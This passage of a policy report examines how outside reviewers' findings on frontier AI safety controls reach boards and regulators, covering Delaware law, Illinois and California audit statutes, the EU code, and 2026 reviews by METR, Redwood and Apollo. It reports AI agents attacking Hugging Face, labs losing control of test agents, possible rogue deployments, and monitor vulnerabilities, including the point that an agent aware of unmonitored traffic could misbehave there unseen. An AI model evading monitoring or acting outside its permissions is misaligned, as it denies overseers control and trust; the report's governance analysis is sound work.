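5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. The auditor may also resign, but resigning doesn't remove this duty.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must tell the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by the end of Wednesday. Because the law requires this, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether to break a client's confidence. Nobody can win a private lawsuit against the auditor over what the report says.

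Auditors have rarely taken the third step, which requires them to conclude that the company paying them responded inadequately. Section 10A also doesn't cover reviewers of AI safety controls, and a dangerous weakness in a monitor may not be illegal.

A contract could copy the sequence without these restrictions. For instance, if the committee hasn't ordered an interim limit within five working days of hearing about a material weakness, the reviewer would write to the full board. If the board takes no action within another five days, the company would have to notify a named public authority, and the reviewer would do so if the company didn't. The authority would receive the finding without the instructions for exploiting it. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be natural choices, because they obtained commitments about safety oversight when they allowed the company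 to restructure. Developers have little reason to volunteer for such a clause, so customers, insurers or lawmakers will probably have to press for it. Existing laws have their own reporting deadlines, mostly for incidents.

### What a warning means for directors in Delaware

Directors also have their own legal duty to the company. Delaware's courts define that duty for OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet, which are incorporated there, as are more than half of large US companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

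The main rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for years they lost almost every such case.

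*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can have a case against directors who never arranged to receive warnings, even if the directors ignored none. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must tell it about such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for the company.

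The 2021 Boeing case involved both situations. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The Delaware Court of Chancery found it reasonable to infer from the shareholders' complaint that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash and then treated that crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case went to trial, so no court made final findings against the directors.

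For an AI developer that sells access to its models, the controls that keep those models from causing serious harm are probably mission critical in the same sense. A written finding addressed to the board committee makes it very hard for a director to claim later that they weren't told. Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue, and since 2025 Delaware has limited these inspections mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The reviewer's report and the board's recorded answer are among the documents a judge is most likely to read.

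The duty has limits as a safety measure. Delaware judges are much more willing to apply it when a company breaks the law than when it takes a lawful risk that turns out badly. Only shareholders can bring these cases, and any money goes to the company, so people harmed by an AI system would get nothing.

### Would companies rather not know?

Some companies may prefer not to receive a written warning if it can be used against their directors. Evidence from financial auditing gives some support to that preference, since companies that reported weak controls before restating their accounts were sued slightly more often than those that restated without having reported any.

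California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, could have a similar effect, because a cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer to keep a shorter list of incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, not on the Delaware duty, but what the company knew is central to his argument. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but told the public about only 27 of these cases (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified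 (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Ignorance would be a poor defence in Delaware, where the directors in *Marchand* were sued for having no system for learning about contamination. A board that receives a warning, orders an interim limit and follows up the repair is in a strong legal position even if the repair fails, because a shareholder would struggle to show bad faith. The board is at much greater legal risk if it receives the warning and does nothing.

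The worry is more serious for companies that want to know as little as the law permits. Because the Delaware duty is weak, a committee that meets twice a year and hears vague summaries may satisfy it. Managers can also ask a reviewer to deliver bad news orally, or hire the reviewer through a law firm and claim that the report is confidential legal advice. Reviewers can make these tactics harder by agreeing before the work starts that every material weakness will go to the committee in writing, and that the committee will write its response beside it. The record then shows that the directors received the warning and what they did about it.

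## What do laws and official codes require?

Contract terms bind only the companies that accept them, and none of the state laws passed by December 2026 requires a developer to give its board an outside reviewer's findings. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring this. Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator that could act on such findings.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

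Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make AI developers hire an independent auditor, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state House passed the Senate's text unchanged by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit rule covers "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. That part of the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor checks a company's conduct against its framework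 as well as the statute.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, and make any recommendations for better compliance. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest.

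The Act doesn't define "material" or "substantially complied", so auditors will have to choose their own thresholds. It uses "material" or "materially" for deviations, changes to a framework, false statements and the risks it covers. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6 percent of revenue, so the published finding may worry managers more than the penalty.

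In the hypothetical monitoring case, the missing recordings are a deviation only if the company's framework promised complete recording. If it did, the auditor must decide whether the deviation is material. Either way, the auditor could describe the gap in the assessment of internal controls, which can also cover weaknesses that don't breach the framework. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to grade weaknesses in that assessment, so one that exposes the model's weights could be reported in a single sentence, just like a late signature.

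### What the Illinois auditor sees and who reads the report

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises, limit note-taking and forbid copying. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

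Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The company makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

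Illinois officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act gives them only the redacted version. An official who suspects that a company has used a security redaction to hide an embarrassing finding will have trouble checking. An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have let that state's attorney general read the auditor's full report, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The 30 days start when the company receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If an auditor discovered the gap in the monitor in March 2028 and delivered the report in mid-December, the company could publish it in mid-January 2029, ten months after the discovery, without missing a deadline.

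The Act does not require the company to show the report to its directors, though they could read the redacted copy on the website. The company must, however, let employees who assess or manage the most serious risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. The board should therefore receive an engineer's anonymous note about the monitor within about three months, but it might never discuss the auditor's finding about the same monitor.

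### Incident reports are a separate duty

Illinois sets much shorter deadlines for incidents than for audit findings. A developer must tell the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

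The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

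A broken monitor does not fall under any of these items. Even if a thief took advantage of the broken monitor to copy the weights, the theft would be reportable under the first item only if someone was hurt. A reviewer who finds a grave weakness before anyone has exploited it therefore can't rely on the 72-hour rule to get it reported to the state.

Large developers must also send the emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A summary could reveal a weak control earlier than the yearly audit would, but the developer writes it and decides how much to include.

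### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 sets rules for them, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. California will call the holders "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires companies to be audited, although some headlines said they did. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states that developers need not hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

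From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning one that assesses controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An audit firm can't assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company, had a major role in the audited work during the previous 12 months.

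AB 1405 is more specific than the Illinois Act about how to report a weakness. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must include:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit, with the evidence behind the results
- for each deficiency, any technical, operational or governance measures that would reasonably address it, if appropriate
- whether the company has followed its own safety standards, where these are within the scope of the audit
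- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

In the monitoring case, the auditor would have to describe a repair, such as connecting the old servers to the monitor. If the company had refused to provide its list of sessions, the auditor would also have to disclose the refusal. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the audit's methods but does not specifically require a list of what the auditor couldn't examine.

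The California law, however, doesn't sort deficiencies into grades. It doesn't define "deficiency" either, and an auditor could comply with an unsorted list of 200 of them. The report goes to the "auditee", the company under audit, but the law doesn't specify that the board must receive it. The law sets no deadline for delivering the report and doesn't require the company to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep a copy for ten years.

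Companies may still want an audit because of a provision in SB 813 on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In an analysis published by Mondaq, a law firm finds the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit that lists a deficiency the company never fixed could presumably help the person suing.

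### Newsom's order and the proposals that followed

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought forward their deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. Key work on the register of auditors is due by 1 December 2027, about a year earlier than the law requires, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom didn't make audits compulsory in the order, but he asked state agencies and outside experts whether the law should require auditors to work inside frontier developers, and whether outsiders should verify the safety documents that developers publish.

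The four experts answered on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommended compulsory independent testing against baseline standards set by the state during training, development and deployment. They also recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Under their plan, California would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked expertise.

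The experts also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR depends on access to the labs, which makes Saurous's account useful evidence. If the state assigned the work, an auditor who graded a weakness harshly would have less reason to fear losing the next contract.

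These are recommendations and not law. California's legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December 2026.

California's existing safety law, SB 53, requires less outside review. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act is very similar to SB 53 in scope and substance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that neither state's law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit.

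### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

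The safety and security chapter requires a developer to have qualified, independent evaluators test its model in addition to running its own tests. There are two exceptions. The developer can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without one if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

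By the time it puts a model on the market, the developer normally gives a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so the AI Office may read a finding in the evaluator's own words. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

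The Code requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. The Code doesn't grade weaknesses, and this is its nearest equivalent to a material weakness. OpenAI has promised to do this, in wording that follows the Code's. In the monitoring case, the developer would have to update its report if it had relied on complete recordings to justify letting agents near the weights.

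The Code is also the only one of these texts that connects outside review to directors. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, and can assign it to a board committee such as the risk or audit committee. Someone such as the head of internal audit should give the board, or another suitable independent body, assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate, with outside help "as appropriate". This gives directors a regular source of information besides the managers who run the controls. However, the Code doesn't require the company to pass on an evaluator's report in full, and "as appropriate" lets the company largely decide when to bring in outsiders.

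Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, requires a report within five days. Unlike the Illinois rule, this requirement applies even if no one is injured.

The duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to breaches of the Act, so departing from the voluntary Code isn't automatically punishable.

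### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 would go beyond the voluntary White House Accord. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

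A federal regulator would give reviewers somewhere to send a serious finding that a board has ignored, but the proposals differ in other ways that affect reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a reviewer would still need criteria from elsewhere, perhaps from the developer's own framework. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would need a reviewer's findings by the time they decide.

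The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator could learn from an engineer that a monitor had stopped working, without waiting for a yearly report. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions, and would let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would need 18 months to take effect.

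All three would leave stronger state laws in place. A draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026 would instead have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. If Congress had passed such a law, it could have halted the Illinois audits before the first one began.

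### Are these rules premature, or too fragmented?

Business groups have argued that governments are regulating AI audits before anyone knows how to do them well. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. It warned that a register without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a software trade group, also opposed the bill in a letter.

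The final text partly reflects the Chamber's point, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for monitoring AI agents. A registered auditor could therefore do shallow work and still satisfy much of the law. However, California requires the register to state that listing an auditor isn't an endorsement.

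Supporters reply that developers shouldn't be the only ones checking their own systems. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). At the hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. The comparison supports having auditors, but it also supports the Chamber's case, because investors can use audited accounts only if accountants broadly agree on what counts as an error. SB 813 tries to address the lack of agreed standards for AI by having the state convene working groups of engineers and safety experts to help identify them.

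The second objection is that the rules are fragmented. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws. For a reviewer, the same flaw in a monitor could be a "material deviation" in Illinois, a "deficiency" in California, and in Europe a fact that has "materially undermined" a safety argument. A company might pay for three reports that each reach a different judgement.

The law firm Crowell & Moring is less worried. Its *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created what is essentially a national framework. Lawmakers have also tried to limit duplication. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law it has designated as equivalent, provided that law requires equally strict audits. Under SB 813, the state must accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable.

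Many supporters of the state laws would also prefer federal ones. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling (Daily Herald), and Newsom has also called for national rules. The case against state laws is therefore strongest where they conflict, and on audit reports they mostly don't. A reviewer can write one report that lists the limits and repairs California asks for, assesses compliance and controls as Illinois requires, and explains whether each weakness undermines the company's safety argument. The reviewer would still have to arrange separately for the report to reach the board, because no American text requires that.

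The table compares the rules on outside review and leaves out incident reports.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs an outside review? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the rules apply to audits that take place | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with two exceptions |
| Which weaknesses must the report cover? | "Material deviations", which the Act doesn't define, plus an assessment of internal controls | Each deficiency the auditor identifies, without grades | No grades; the developer updates its report if its safety argument is "materially undermined" |
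| Who receives the report? | The company, then two state offices in redacted form | The company | The AI Office, within the developer's Model Report |
| By when? | 30 days after the company receives it; no deadline for the auditor | No deadline | Normally by the model's release, with later updates |
| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted copy | Nothing required | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
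| Must the board receive it? | No | No | The board or another independent body gets assurance about risk processes, but not necessarily the report |

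## Can outside reviewers report what they find?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outside reviewers of an American developer mostly see what the company agrees to show them and publish on terms the company has accepted. Much of the public evidence about those terms comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator, because it describes them alongside its findings.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and charge for usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors fund METR and committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A company that dislikes METR's findings therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can refuse to give METR access again.

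### Four companies and a silent exit

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

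METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve the text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Some other agreements gave the company more control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR still reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Companies with a right of approval don't always remove bad news, but readers can't see what a reviewer left out to get approval.

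METR is unusually frank about having agreed to let any company leave the four-company exercise without public notice until that company approved the use of its information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. A company with alarming results would have the strongest reason to leave, so an unannounced exit could make the industry look safer than it is. METR could make any exit visible next time by naming the participants on the first day.

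METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful auditor would also leave out weak claims. But a director would want to know if their company had the worst monitoring of the four, and METR wrote the public report to avoid showing this.

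### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three researchers investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July.

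The visit was originally planned for two days. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and returned twice, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. If they had accepted the first set, they would have published conclusions based on incomplete records. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

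OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stand by their findings. But they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

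Changes of emphasis are harder to detect than redactions, because a softened sentence leaves no visible mark. They can also matter more to a board, since busy directors act on whatever comes first in the report. A reviewer could address this by logging every change management requests and sending the log to the board committee with the final report.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitor

METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

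METR found several new vulnerabilities that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. It also estimated that the system could monitor only 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or an equally strong or stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

On that estimate, incomplete coverage limits how much even an excellent monitor could catch. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reads, and agents misbehave equally often in monitored and unmonitored traffic. At 94 percent coverage it catches about 85 percent of all misbehaviour (0.94 × 0.90), and at 75 percent coverage about 68 percent. An agent that knew which traffic the monitor skipped could misbehave only there, and the monitor would catch none of it.

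OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not tell readers about redactions without permission. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its "production safeguards". METR and Redwood have not verified the patches, so a board that wants a retest before closing a finding should treat these vulnerabilities as open. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so its coverage may have improved since.

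### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's longest review of 2026 was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The review examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to build controls. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

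Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone with only the public report could not have established this. In May, METR (2026) had also published its view that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research,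 partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

The table compares the four reviews.

| Review | Time and access | Company's power over the public text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four companies, February to March | One month; internal models and non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave without notice |
| Hugging Face incident | Six days on site; transcripts | Redact non-public information |
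| OpenAI's monitor, July to August | Three weeks; code, documents and some staff | Redact sensitive information; reviewers could not independently disclose this |
| Anthropic's research, August to October | 11 weeks; internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information |

The public does not know whether a board committee received any of these reports in full. Directors can read the public versions, but a director who had only the public summary for OpenAI's monitor would know much less than the managers who received 61 pages.

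### The dispute over who controls the text

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators into the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day, and the company later said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in the negotiations, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

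Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluation firms, however, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

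Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check what the draft contracts contained. But Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval rights over some reports, and OpenAI confirmed that it decides what is confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It adds that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic may have the right to approve its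 reports.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though it says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic, its first client, happy.

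Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to sell Claude to large organisations, and said about 30,000 Accenture employees would learn to use it. A critical report on Claude's safeguards could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement, and it had more than 200 signatures by October. The signatories wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators, and that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with those developers. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. The signatories also opposed any payment that depends on the findings, which would still allow a fixed fee from the company under review. They wrote that evaluators need independent control of their findings,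 broad access and protection from retaliation.

METR may join the work at Anthropic using its own funds. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, dispute its independence too, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers only part of the criticism, because social ties can influence a reviewer without any payment. The published record is better evidence, and in 2026 it includes several findings unfavorable to Anthropic.

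### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said Balesni took care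 to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and promised to keep working with outside evaluators. Financial Express reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also says it will remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

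The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three researchers of mishandling, and employers often have legal reasons not to. The researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as victims of retaliation. Either way, the dismissals may make other engineers wary of talking to evaluators.

A developer could reduce this fear by giving employees a written list of what they may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who sticks to it. The board committee could also review any dismissal of an employee who had recently spoken to a reviewer. If OpenAI's account is correct, both measures would have helped the company, because it could have pointed to the rule the researchers broke and to directors who had examined the evidence.

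### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
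- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than what METR proposed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

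Apollo published the most detailed terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. In each, Apollo will state its methods, conclusions and limitations, and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

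This improves on the terms of the summer review of OpenAI's monitor. If Apollo finds that the safeguards would probably miss a certain kind of deception and OpenAI redacts the test results, Apollo can still publish its conclusion, state that the main evidence is missing, and explain how much this weakens the published case. A director who reads this can then ask management for the redacted results.

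The terms for information from employees are stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for most of October, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because engineers are sometimes wrong and casual remarks make poor evidence, but it also gives management a chance to work out who talked.

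OpenAI also controls much of the access. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

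OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both the criticism and the reply.

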